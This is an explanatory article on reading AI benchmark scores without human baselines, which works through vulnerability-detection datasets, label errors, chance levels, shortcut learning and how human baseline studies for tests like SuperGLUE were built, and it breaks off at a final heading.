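# Interpreting AI benchmark scores without human baselines: how to tell what a security or persuasion score means

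## Why a score alone does not show how able a model is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to give an AI model a numerical score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark used as a reference point for measuring elevations. AI benchmarks often have no such reference point. To interpret a score of 90%, a reader needs to compare it with something whose meaning is known, such as the score from guessing, a threshold chosen by experts, or people's results. A human baseline is the measured result of a described group of people who did the same tasks under stated conditions. The lack of a human baseline causes the most trouble when a high score might be a warning, as in tests of breaking into computers or changing people's minds.

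In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this problem in a forum comment on Google DeepMind's published tests for dangerous capabilities. In some of these tests, the model looked for vulnerabilities (software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit) in public datasets such as DiverseVul. Greenblatt asked whether a score of 90% on DiverseVul would be "wildly superhuman" or "very subhuman", and whether it would correspond to having or lacking any particular ability to attack computer systems. As far as he could tell, nobody had a human baseline for these datasets or knew what the various scores corresponded to.

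He also thought the code samples gave too little context to tell whether they contained a vulnerability, though he had looked at DiverseVul himself and was less sure of the others. He considered picking out security fixes from other changes to a program a poor measure of security skill, and wondered whether models did it mainly by reading the programmers' comments. He cared most about models that use tools and reason step by step before answering, and he doubted that the tests allowed for this. He added that if nobody wanted to interpret the scores, a simpler and less noisy measure would be next-token loss on text about computer security, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of that text.

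Greenblatt was less certain about the persuasion tests, which he said he had not studied in depth. He worried that much of the work of influencing events is deciding whom to influence and what to get them to do. Someone replied that in some scenarios humans would make those decisions and the model would only do the talking. Greenblatt had been thinking of a model that acts mostly on its own. He granted that somebody might use models to swing votes by talking to huge numbers of people, but said it might then be better to test political persuasion directly.

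Greenblatt leaned towards leaving the vulnerability tests out of the paper. Someone who replied in the thread shared his doubts about how much anyone could conclude from the results, but considered the tests "way above the bar" for reporting. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because once the tasks are public, somebody can give them to people and supply the comparison needed to answer Greenblatt's question.

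Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 test in which the Israeli firm A Security generated web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, found 93% of them in every run. The runners-up found 86%, a difference of one vulnerability out of 14. The test improves on older datasets because the applications were new, so no model could have trained on them. But A Security compared the models only with each other, so the scores don't show whether a competent human tester would have found five of the vulnerabilities or all 14.

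### From the number to a claim about danger

People who quote a score usually want to say something larger, and they can get there only by way of several separate claims. Take an invented example. A company gives a model 1,000 short pieces of code, half of which contain a vulnerability, and the model sorts 90% of them correctly. The company might then claim that:

1. the model scored 90% on the test;
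2. the model did better on the test than professional code reviewers do;
3. the model is better than professional reviewers at finding vulnerabilities;
4. the model's release would make successful attacks on companies more likely.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort that evaluators make to get the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post from the site AI Lab Watch, reports that Meta published a security benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, without any such effort, and that a Google team later used basic techniques to raise performance on one class of its tests from 5% to 100%.

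Even if the 90% is sound, the comparison with reviewers can be wrong. The company may have heard that people score about 75%, when those people were students who spent a minute on each piece. If it paid professional reviewers to do the same pieces with their usual tools and no time pressure, they might average 96%.

In another version of the story, the professional reviewers average 80% and the model scores higher. But the vulnerable pieces of code come mostly from a few old projects with a recognisable style, and the model has learned to recognise that style. On code from other projects, the reviewers still average 80%, while the model drops to 55%, a little better than chance. The model is therefore much worse than the reviewers at identifying vulnerable code, even though it beat them on the test.

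Even if the model still scores 90% on fresh code, and so does find vulnerabilities better than the reviewers, attacks may not become more likely. Somebody still has to turn the vulnerability into a working attack, reach a system that has it and avoid detection there. If attackers already know of more vulnerabilities than they have time to use, a better way of finding them adds little. Defenders may also run the model first and fix what it finds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder between an actor and some harm. Every actor starts with some of the rungs, AI adds others, and some may still be missing. An evaluation of danger therefore has to measure how the model's performance changes a credible path to harm, while most benchmarks measure only whether the model can do a task.

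These gaps are easy to miss because the claims often use the same noun. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that a benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", so the score seems to carry over, although the systems, the work and the conditions all differ. Vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of invented material because of how the tools were built, but a later evaluation found such material on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds also draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, that the same observations always fit more than one description. In the invented example, "finds vulnerabilities" and "recognises the style of a few old projects" fit the 1,000 answers equally well. We could tell them apart with code from other projects, but not with another 1,000 pieces from the same ones.

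Reynolds quotes the testing theorist Michael Kane, who wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and adds that the links must first form a chain. Write $C_1$ for the inference from a benchmark to a skill, $C_2$ for the inference from a skill to a harm, and $\mathrm{Warr}(C)$ for "the evidence for $C$ is good enough for the use in question". Then

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

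Good evidence for each inference is not enough to support the whole chain from benchmark to harm, because the same term may refer to different abilities in different studies. In one study, "security skill" may mean a chatbot's ability to sort snippets of code, while in the next it may mean the ability of a program with tools to work inside a network for a day.

A December 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was far closer to a real attack than any collection of snippets, but it was still hard to judge from the results how dangerous the models were. AISI built a simulated company network with serious defences and gave each model one objective inside it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the objective in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6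 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

That is strong evidence of skill. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also noted that the models might have done better with improved tools, a bigger budget or a human guide. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He did think it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. That judgement relies on his agency's knowledge of how those companies protect themselves, which more runs on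 the simulated network could not have provided.

### Reading a score against people or against a standard

Testing specialists distinguish two ways to read a result. A norm-referenced reading compares a test-taker with others, as when a school reports that a pupil came in the top tenth of the year. A criterion-referenced reading compares the result with a described standard. Driving tests are read this way, so every candidate on a given day may pass, and the best of a bad group may fail. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of short-term memory, which a tester can score by how many two-digit numbers a person can remember, without comparing that person with anyone else.

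Greenblatt asks both kinds of question. Whether 90% is superhuman or subhuman depends on how the model ranks among people. Whether it corresponds to a specific ability to attack computer systems depends on a standard, and answering one question may leave the other open. A model could spot one type of error better than any specialist and still be unable to complete an attack. A model clearly worse than a good specialist could also be dangerous, because it costs little to run and an attacker can run a thousand copies.

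AI companies' own rules mostly use standards. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its coming model Astra. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities. The company based its conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments.

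Applying a threshold to a benchmark also requires a cut score, the score that counts as showing that the model has reached the threshold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers choose one but concedes that this is hard. A developer that cannot determine the cut score could at least set a lower score that triggers a closer look. When the post came out, DeepMind was grading models from 0 to 4 on most of its dangerous-capability tests but had not set thresholds on that scale in advance, so a grade of 3 had no agreed consequence.

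*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations, allows scores to be interpreted with or without a human baseline. If there is a baseline, it calls for developers to report the human results with their statistical uncertainty, and any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took. If there isn't, it says developers should explain why and offer another means of interpretation, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. Earlier models' scores are probably the weakest of these substitutes. They show that a new model's performance has changed, but not how able it is, unless somebody already knows what the earlier models could do in practice.

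### Superhuman compared with whom

"Superhuman" should mean better than a named human group on a named task, and "subhuman" should mean worse, but people often leave out the group. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that on many benchmarks, language models count as "superhuman" when they exceed the average human accuracy on the questions. That comparison is informative for reading comprehension, but it would tell us almost nothing about skill at finding flaws in software, because the average adult cannot do it at all and even a mediocre student of computer security would count as superhuman.

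"Human level" has the same problem, because it doesn't specify which humans. On a security test, it could refer to novices, the median professional, the best specialist in that kind of flaw, or a team that divides the work, and these groups differ widely in skill. The comparison also depends on what is measured. In one set of security contests, AI-assisted teams solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more of them, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

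Romero and colleagues trace some of the contradictory headlines about AI and people to this source. Specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and recent models score 85–88%, while some evaluations of AI agents put the best systems at only 50–70% of human performance. The tasks differ, and so do the humans, who are often whoever was easy to recruit. The remedy that Romero and colleagues propose is to rate each question by the share of the whole world's population that could answer it. If $p$ is that share, the question's level is

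$$L = -\log_B(p).$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer has level 3. The scale combines the two readings, since the rubrics describe what a question demands and the share of people who can answer it gives the levels a common unit.

Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues have language models estimate $p$ from the results of smaller groups. Their checks against known subgroups found low errors for the best version of the method, but those checks covered school tests and general reasoning. The scale also doesn't show how common a specialised skill is among specialists. If one person in 10,000 could find a given software flaw, the flaw is at level 4 whether most professional testers could find it or only a handful could.

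### Beyond the best human

Chess is the usual example of a skill where "superhuman" has a clear meaning. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an evaluator in 1970 who has grandmasters grade a program's moves. This would have worked well for decades. It would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win, and about ten years later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess ability could still be measured because programs can play each other.

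The arithmetic is simple. Under the Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, a player rated $R_A$ can expect the following share of the points against a player rated $R_B$:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

If the best human chess player is rated 2800, one program 3200 and another 3600, the weaker program should take about 91% of the points against the human, and the stronger program about 91% against the weaker. The ratings also imply that the stronger program would take 99% against the human, even if they never play each other. The scale can keep extending upward as long as new programs beat old ones. The whole scale is norm-referenced, and it needs no human judge because the rules of chess determine who wins.

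Most skills can't be tested in such a contest, so somebody has to write an answer key, and a model loses marks for correct answers that the key's author got wrong. Manheim's example is a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. This counts as an error against the doctors' labels and lowers the system's score. Only a check on the same patients a year later would show that the system was right, and Manheim doubts that anyone would do one. Where people and models both get full marks, the test cannot show which is better, or by how much.

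Some skills, such as mathematics, fall in between. A checker can verify a proof that no human could have found, so a mathematics test may reveal superhuman ability even without an opponent. Computer security is partly similar, because an intrusion either reaches its objective or does not, regardless of who attempts it. The labels on a dataset of code snippets have no such independent check, so a model's 90% score on them can be no more informative than the labels themselves.

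## Audits of the tests: chance level, wrong answers and missing context

Evaluators can learn a good deal about a score by auditing the test, without recruiting anyone to take it. An audit can establish the chance level, which is the score of a system that ignores the content, and the ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect solver could get given the errors in the answer key. It can also show whether the questions require the skill the test is named for, but it can't show where people would fall between chance and the ceiling. DiverseVul, the dataset in Greenblatt's question about a score of 90%, is a good example because several teams have audited it.

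Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, collected 7,514 code changes made to fix security problems in 797 projects. They split the code into functions, named blocks of code that each do one job. If a fix changed a function, they labelled the old version "vulnerable" and the new version "not vulnerable". They also labelled every unchanged function in the same files "not vulnerable".

### What a constant answer scores

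DiverseVul has 18,945 vulnerable functions. The text of the paper gives 330,492 as the number of non-vulnerable functions, but a table in it seems to give that figure as the total. A program that always answers "not vulnerable" without reading the code would score 94.6% if the text is right, or 94.3% if the table is. A model with 90% accuracy therefore does worse than this program.

That doesn't make the model useless, because accuracy treats all errors alike. A model that makes 100 errors on 1,000 functions, 57 of them vulnerable, is 90% accurate whichever errors it makes. If it catches all 57 and raises 100 false alarms, a reviewer could read the 157 flagged functions instead of all 1,000 and miss no vulnerable ones. If it misses all 57 and raises 43 false alarms, it would be worse than having no model.

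For this reason researchers also report precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, and recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ so that it is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The model that catches everything has a precision of 36%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 53%. The one that misses everything has an F1 of zero.

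Chen and colleagues trained 11 types of model on DiverseVul merged with five older datasets. The best, NatGen, had an accuracy of 92.3%, a precision of 52%, a recall of 43% and an F1 of 47%. About 7.9% of the merged functions are vulnerable, so always answering "not vulnerable" would have an accuracy of about 92.1%. Out of 10,000 functions, NatGen would correctly flag about 342 of the 790 vulnerable ones and wrongly flag about 320 others. It would get only 22 more answers right than always answering "not vulnerable", even though it would find nearly half of the vulnerable functions. Chen and colleagues still considered it impractical, because a project may contain tens of thousands of functions and few analysts would read hundreds of false alarms.

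F1 also has a chance level, which depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test. A program that flags every function has perfect recall, and its precision equals that share. This gives an F1 of about 11% on DiverseVul and 67% on a test where half the functions are vulnerable. An F1 of 60% would therefore be far above chance on DiverseVul but worse than flagging everything on the balanced test.

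### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has two possible answers, a fraction $e$ of its labels are wrong, and these errors have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. A model with true accuracy $a$ gets a point when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is then

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 80%, and a detector that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. We can rewrite the formula as

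$$m - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

so with the same 20% of errors, the gap between any two models shrinks to 60% of its true size. A model that scored 90% on this test would be above the ceiling. That can happen only if the label errors are not independent of the model's answers, most likely because the model has learned to reproduce them.

Most of the known errors in vulnerability datasets are functions wrongly labelled "vulnerable". If a programmer fixes a function by giving it an extra input, every function that calls it has to change too, and all of them get the label "vulnerable". Chen and colleagues checked 50 such labels in DiverseVul and found only 60% of them correct. If the "not vulnerable" labels are all correct, 2.3% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong, and a perfect detector would score nearly 98% accuracy. But it would flag only 60% of the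 functions labelled vulnerable, so its F1 could not exceed 75%.

Two other teams made similar checks. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three people vote on 50 functions from each of several datasets. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, reviewed 100 functions from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team judged correct.

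| Dataset | Chen and colleagues, or Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 39% |
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% |
| PrimeVul | 86% and 92%, for two labelling rules | not checked |

Some of the disagreement comes from small samples and from different definitions of a vulnerable function. Chen and colleagues counted a label as wrong if the flaw was spread over several functions and nobody could recognise it from one of them alone. An earlier team, whose work Risse and colleagues discuss, accepted the label if the function only called a vulnerable one. That team also checked the "not vulnerable" labels, and found 80% of Devign's labels correct overall. Manual labelling does not guarantee correct labels either. Three security researchers spent about 600 hours labelling Devign, but they judged whole code changes, and each verdict was then applied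 to every function the change touched.

If 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are correct, a perfect detector could reach an F1 of about 56%. Yet Risse and colleagues cite a published detector with an F1 of 96%. Finding real vulnerabilities could not produce that score, so the detector must have learned to predict the labels, including the wrong ones.

Overlap between training and test data probably raises scores too. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set also appeared in its training set, identical except for spacing. To remove these problems, they built PrimeVul. They dropped duplicates, tested models on newer code than they had trained on, and labelled a function vulnerable only on stronger evidence, for example if it was the only function the fix had changed. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul after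 training on BigVul, but only 3% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score to 18%.

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 others, so always answering "not vulnerable" is 97.3% accurate. The five open models that Ding and colleagues trained were all slightly less accurate than that. These models were small by present standards, and their results matter here mainly because they show how much of the earlier success came from the BigVul dataset itself.

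Reading code by hand limits an audit to small samples. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, had AI agents test all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by running the code. For each function, an agent rebuilt the program as it stood before and after the fix, looked for an input that made the old version fail, and checked whether the labelled function caused the failure and whether the fix stopped it. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%. Another 22.3% remained undecided, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that there isn't one, and the agents could not properly test the last 1.5%. Even if every decision the agents made was right, the true share of wrong labels could be from about 19% to 43%.

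Two of the researchers reviewed 581 of the decisions without seeing the agents' conclusions. Their consensus supported at least 90% of the confirmations and 92.6% of the corrections. Agreement with manual labels from other sources was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 to 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

Zhang and Chen then rescored five existing detectors with the corrected labels. F1 fell for all five, by 4 to 27 points on BigVul and by 5 to 9 on DiverseVul. If the label errors had been independent of the detectors' answers, correcting them should have raised most scores, so the fall suggests the detectors had learned the errors. The fall doesn't prove this, because the corrected datasets also leave out the undecided functions, and F1 tends to drop when vulnerable functions become rarer.

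### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Greenblatt also worried about missing context, and Risse and colleagues measured how often it matters in the functions they had confirmed as vulnerable. For example, one function in DiverseVul splits data into a given number of pieces and crashes if that number is zero. Whether this can happen depends on the rest of the program, since every function that calls it may check the number first. All 151 confirmed vulnerabilities, from three datasets, depended on something outside the function, usually the inputs it received or the behaviour of another function it called.

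The problem also affects functions labelled secure. Risse and colleagues took 90 of them and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. They concluded that whether an isolated function is vulnerable is a badly defined question, though 88% of the 81 studies they surveyed asked it.

This is strong evidence that nobody can be certain about these functions from the code alone, but a reviewer might still do better than a coin flip. For example, a reviewer who sees a division with no check for zero might guess that the programmer forgot to check elsewhere too, and might be right more often than not. Missing context therefore lowers the highest achievable score, but the audit did not measure by how much.

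Samples with better labels can still lack the context needed for a reliable judgement. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports this problem in many of the PrimeVul samples its authors checked by hand, so they had to screen the samples before using them.

Showing models more of the program has had mixed results. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) compared models that saw only the target function with models that also saw the functions calling it or called by it, and found that the extra code did not consistently improve accuracy. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026), simply appending the surrounding code could make strong models worse. A system that selected the relevant parts and trained a model to reason about them reached 68% accuracy on a balanced version of PrimeVul, compared with 57% for the best model without context and 50% for guessing. This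 comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the context and how much from the training.

Real security work includes finding the relevant code. *VulContextBench* (2026) tests this by scoring AI coding agents on whether they retrieve the context that a vulnerability depends on. It also audits every case instead of trusting the original labels. A score on such a test is easier to interpret than one on DiverseVul because the answer is at least available to the system being tested.

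### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If the functions contain too little information, the high scores in earlier studies need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier that used only how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring word order. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The classifier's F1 was 86% on BigVul, against 96% for the best published detector, and 62% on Devign, against 68%. On DiverseVul it scored only 11%, about what a program gets by flagging every function, against 48% for the best detector. So word counts don't work as a shortcut on DiverseVul, although other shortcuts might.

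When Chen and colleagues tested models on projects that had not appeared in training, the F1 of one of their best models fell from 49% to 9.4%. They did not establish the cause, but suggested that the models might have overfitted to patterns in particular projects. The invented company's model failed in much the same way.

PrimeVul includes a test that makes this kind of shortcut less useful. It pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, and a model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the fixed one. The two versions come from the same project and share most of their text, so recognising the project does not help. A model that gives the same answer for every function scores zero.

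In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave seven models six sets of such pairs, showing them one function at a time. The models got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right. The next table compares three of the models with two programs that ignore the code, all on the largest set of pairs.

| | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 on single functions |
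|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for each function | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the seven models, but its score is no higher than that of a program that flags everything. Across all the models and sets of pairs, F1 rose mostly with how often a model flagged both versions, and was almost unrelated to how many pairs the model got right.

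Claude Opus 4.8 got fewer pairs right than random guessing would, because it usually gave both versions the same answer. When it gave them different answers, it was right nine times out of ten. It got only 2% of pairs backwards, whereas random guessing would get as many backwards as right.

A single chance level of 25% is therefore misleading here. If a program flags each function with probability $p$ regardless of the code, its expected shares of correct and reversed pairs are both

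$$p(1-p),$$

which reaches 25% only when $p$ is one half. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives an expected score of zero for any such program. They also tested 61 smaller open models. For 37 of the 68 models altogether, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

These results don't show that the models were incapable of finding vulnerabilities. The models saw isolated functions, some of which may be impossible to judge, and most of the pairs had labels derived from fixes in the usual way. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, and their models predate OpenAI's GPT-6 series. The two versions in a pair also tend to differ in length, because fixes usually add code. The fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a model shown both versions together and asked which was vulnerable could usually answer correctly by picking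 the shorter one.

Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge allow a different kind of shortcut. WMDP-Bio is a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote to measure knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Guessing scores 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4},$$

so a score of 50% means that it knows a third of the answers. But a model can sometimes spot the right option without knowing any biology, perhaps because it is longer or more carefully worded than the others. If that worked on a fifth of the questions, chance level would rise to 40%, and a score of 50% would mean that the model knew only a sixth of the remaining answers. An auditor can estimate the true share by hiding the questions and showing a model only the options.

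In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) allowed for this problem by testing knowledge in two formats. They filtered material about dangerous biology out of the models' training text, then gave the models a "robust" multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio and a cloze version, in which a model completes a text instead of picking a lettered option. The filtered models scored at chance level on the cloze version.

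O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by altering the models' internal activity, tuning the changes to produce right answers on 32 other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but not on the cloze version. They speculate that the altered models had picked up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, a multiple-choice score can rise without any gain in biological knowledge.

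A score at chance level shows that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but not that it could not help a person who has the right documents. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt.

### How specialists do on the same functions

None of these audits measured how well people can do the task that the models did. The people who came closest were the auditors. Two security researchers on Risse's team independently judged 300 functions labelled vulnerable, with a limit of 15 minutes for each, and the work took more than 150 hours in all. They agreed on 82% of the functions before discussing the rest. If both were right equally often, with accuracy $a$, and made their mistakes independently, then

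$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.82,$$

which gives an accuracy of 90% for each of them.

This can't serve as the missing human baseline for Greenblatt's 90%. The researchers could read the fix and, where there was one, the public report on the vulnerability, while a model usually sees only the function. Their sample was also far more balanced. About half of its functions turned out to be vulnerable, so giving the same answer every time would have scored about 50% rather than 94%. If the researchers shared some misconceptions, they would also have agreed on wrong answers, and their real accuracy would be below 90%.

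Specialists who saw only the function would presumably do worse, but nobody knows by how much. Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge that nobody measured human accuracy on their pairs, so even a model that got only 18% of them right might be as accurate as a professional reviewer working from the same code.

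## Studies in which people take the same test

Evaluators could measure how well people do by giving the same functions to professional reviewers and marking their answers by the same rule. They would have to decide whom to recruit and how many, which questions to use, how much time, help and pay to offer, and how to combine the reviewers' answers into one score. Each choice can change a human baseline by several points, which may be as much as the gap between people and the best model.

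### The baselines for SuperGLUE and SQuAD

Human baselines can be poor, as they turned out to be in research on language understanding, where models passed them early. Researchers made SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks, because models had become too good for an older set, GLUE. According to Stanford University's AI Index (2021), models soon reached human level on SuperGLUE too. By 2023, people ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on the one for SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages.

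Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how people had earned these scores. On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only part of the test, while the AI systems answered all of it. The rule for scoring people also changed from task to task. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Items people answered | Scoring of people | People | Best system |
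|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 100 of 3,245 | majority vote of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 500 of 3,000 | majority vote of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) | all 166 | majority vote of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |

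Pay varied just as much. Workers on six of the tasks earned $23.75 an hour. On ReCoRD, another reading task, 2,257 online workers earned an average of $3.60, and the best system beat them by 4.7 points. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of that gap. This is plausible, but they had no better-paid group on the same task for comparison. The SQuAD workers earned about $10 an hour. They were advised to answer five questions in two minutes on the first version and to spend a minute on each question on the second.

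The first version of SQuAD also had an odd rule for scoring people. At least three people answered each question, and one answer was treated as the "human" answer and marked against the others. Someone who highlighted a slightly longer phrase than the others could lose the mark for an exact match even with a correct answer, so the rule probably made people look worse than they were.

Errors in the answer key can lower people's scores more than systems' scores. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the key, washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader is marked wrong, but a system may be marked right because it has learned the labellers' habits, as vulnerability detectors seem to have done on BigVul.

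An earlier study of GLUE, which Declerck and colleagues discuss, kept only the questions on which five people all agreed. This shifted the comparison between people and AI systems in people's favour by more than three points on average. Some of that shift is automatic, because removing the questions people disagree on also removes many of their errors. More tellingly, the systems scored lower on the agreed questions than on the full test for some tasks, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the labels.

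Declerck and colleagues also asked 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen to judge six items from WiC, such as whether "line" means the same in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". The majority agreed with the answer key on only three of the six. These results show that on some questions, "human error" is disagreement with whoever wrote the key. Six items are too few to give an error rate for the whole test, particularly if the team picked them because they were doubtful.

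Declerck and colleagues concluded that no real evidence showed the systems were superhuman, but that nobody could claim the opposite either, because nobody had compared the systems with people under fair conditions.

### What 100 questions can show

On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. The human figure comes from only 100 questions. If these were a random sample of the test, the standard error of the human score, which is the typical size of its random error, is

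$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 83% to 95%, and the system's 92.4% lies inside it. The system answered 3,245 questions, so its own standard error is only about half a point. The gap of 3.4 points is about 1.1 standard errors, and chance alone would often produce one that large.

People would have had to answer about 350 questions for a gap of this size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and nearly 800 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.4 points.

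A cheaper way to reduce the error is to score the system on the same 100 questions that people answered. Suppose people get 11 wrong and the system gets 8 wrong, including six that people also miss. The system then correctly answers five questions that people miss, and misses two that people answer correctly. Its lead of three points has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.1 if people and the system had answered separate sets of 100 questions. Using the same questions also ensures that neither side gets an easier set.

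None of this corrects for the majority vote. If each person answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and people make their mistakes independently, a majority of five is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

This is about 89% when $p$ is about 74%. The BoolQ workers must have shared some mistakes, for example on questions with a wrong key, so a typical worker probably scored somewhere between 74% and 89%. SuperGLUE also admitted to the main task only workers who had done at least as well as the median worker in a training round. "Human performance" on BoolQ is therefore the performance of a panel of five above-average online workers.

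Whether to report the average person, a majority vote or the best person depends on what the comparison is for. A company that wants to know whether a model could take over one reviewer's work needs the average individual score. If the company normally has three reviewers check everything, it needs the score of three reviewers together.

Luck inflates the best individual score, though that score seems the right one for deciding whether a model outperforms any human. Suppose 15 people who all have a true accuracy of 60% take a 50-question test. The top scorer will get about 72% on average. An evaluator can correct for this by giving the top scorer a new set of questions. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every person's answers, which would let readers calculate the average, the majority vote and the spread.

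### A baseline for a test of vulnerable code

These lessons suggest that answering Greenblatt's question about a 90% score on DiverseVul would require testing professional code reviewers who know the programming language. They should see exactly what the model sees, which for most published scores is an isolated function. A second group could have the whole program and their usual tools. The first group's results would show whether the model beats people at the test, while the second group's would show how well professionals do the real job, which could be far better than they do on the test.

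The sample needs enough reviewers and enough functions. With $R$ reviewers who all judge the same $F$ functions, the standard error of their average score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{F}},$$

where $\sigma_R$ measures how much reviewers differ in skill and $\sigma_F$ how much functions differ in difficulty. (This leaves out a smaller term for one-off slips.) Say that reviewers' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the share of reviewers who judge a function correctly has a standard deviation of 30 points from one function to the next. Ten reviewers and 100 functions then give a standard error of about 3.9 points. Doubling the number of reviewers lowers it to 3.5, and doubling the number of functions lowers it to 3.3. If the model judges the same functions, part of the error from the choice of functions cancels out, to the extent that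 people and the model find the same ones hard.

In Risse and colleagues' study, two researchers needed about 15 minutes for each function. At that speed, ten reviewers who each reviewed 100 functions would spend 250 hours in total. At $200 an hour, the study would cost $50,000, which is a lot for an academic team but very little for a company training a frontier model.

A random sample of 100 functions from DiverseVul would contain only five or six labelled vulnerable. An evaluator would need to add more of these, tell the reviewers roughly how many to expect, and test the model on the same mixture. Someone should also check the labels first, or the study will repeat BoolQ's mistake of marking correct answers wrong.

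### Experts and the Virology Capabilities Test

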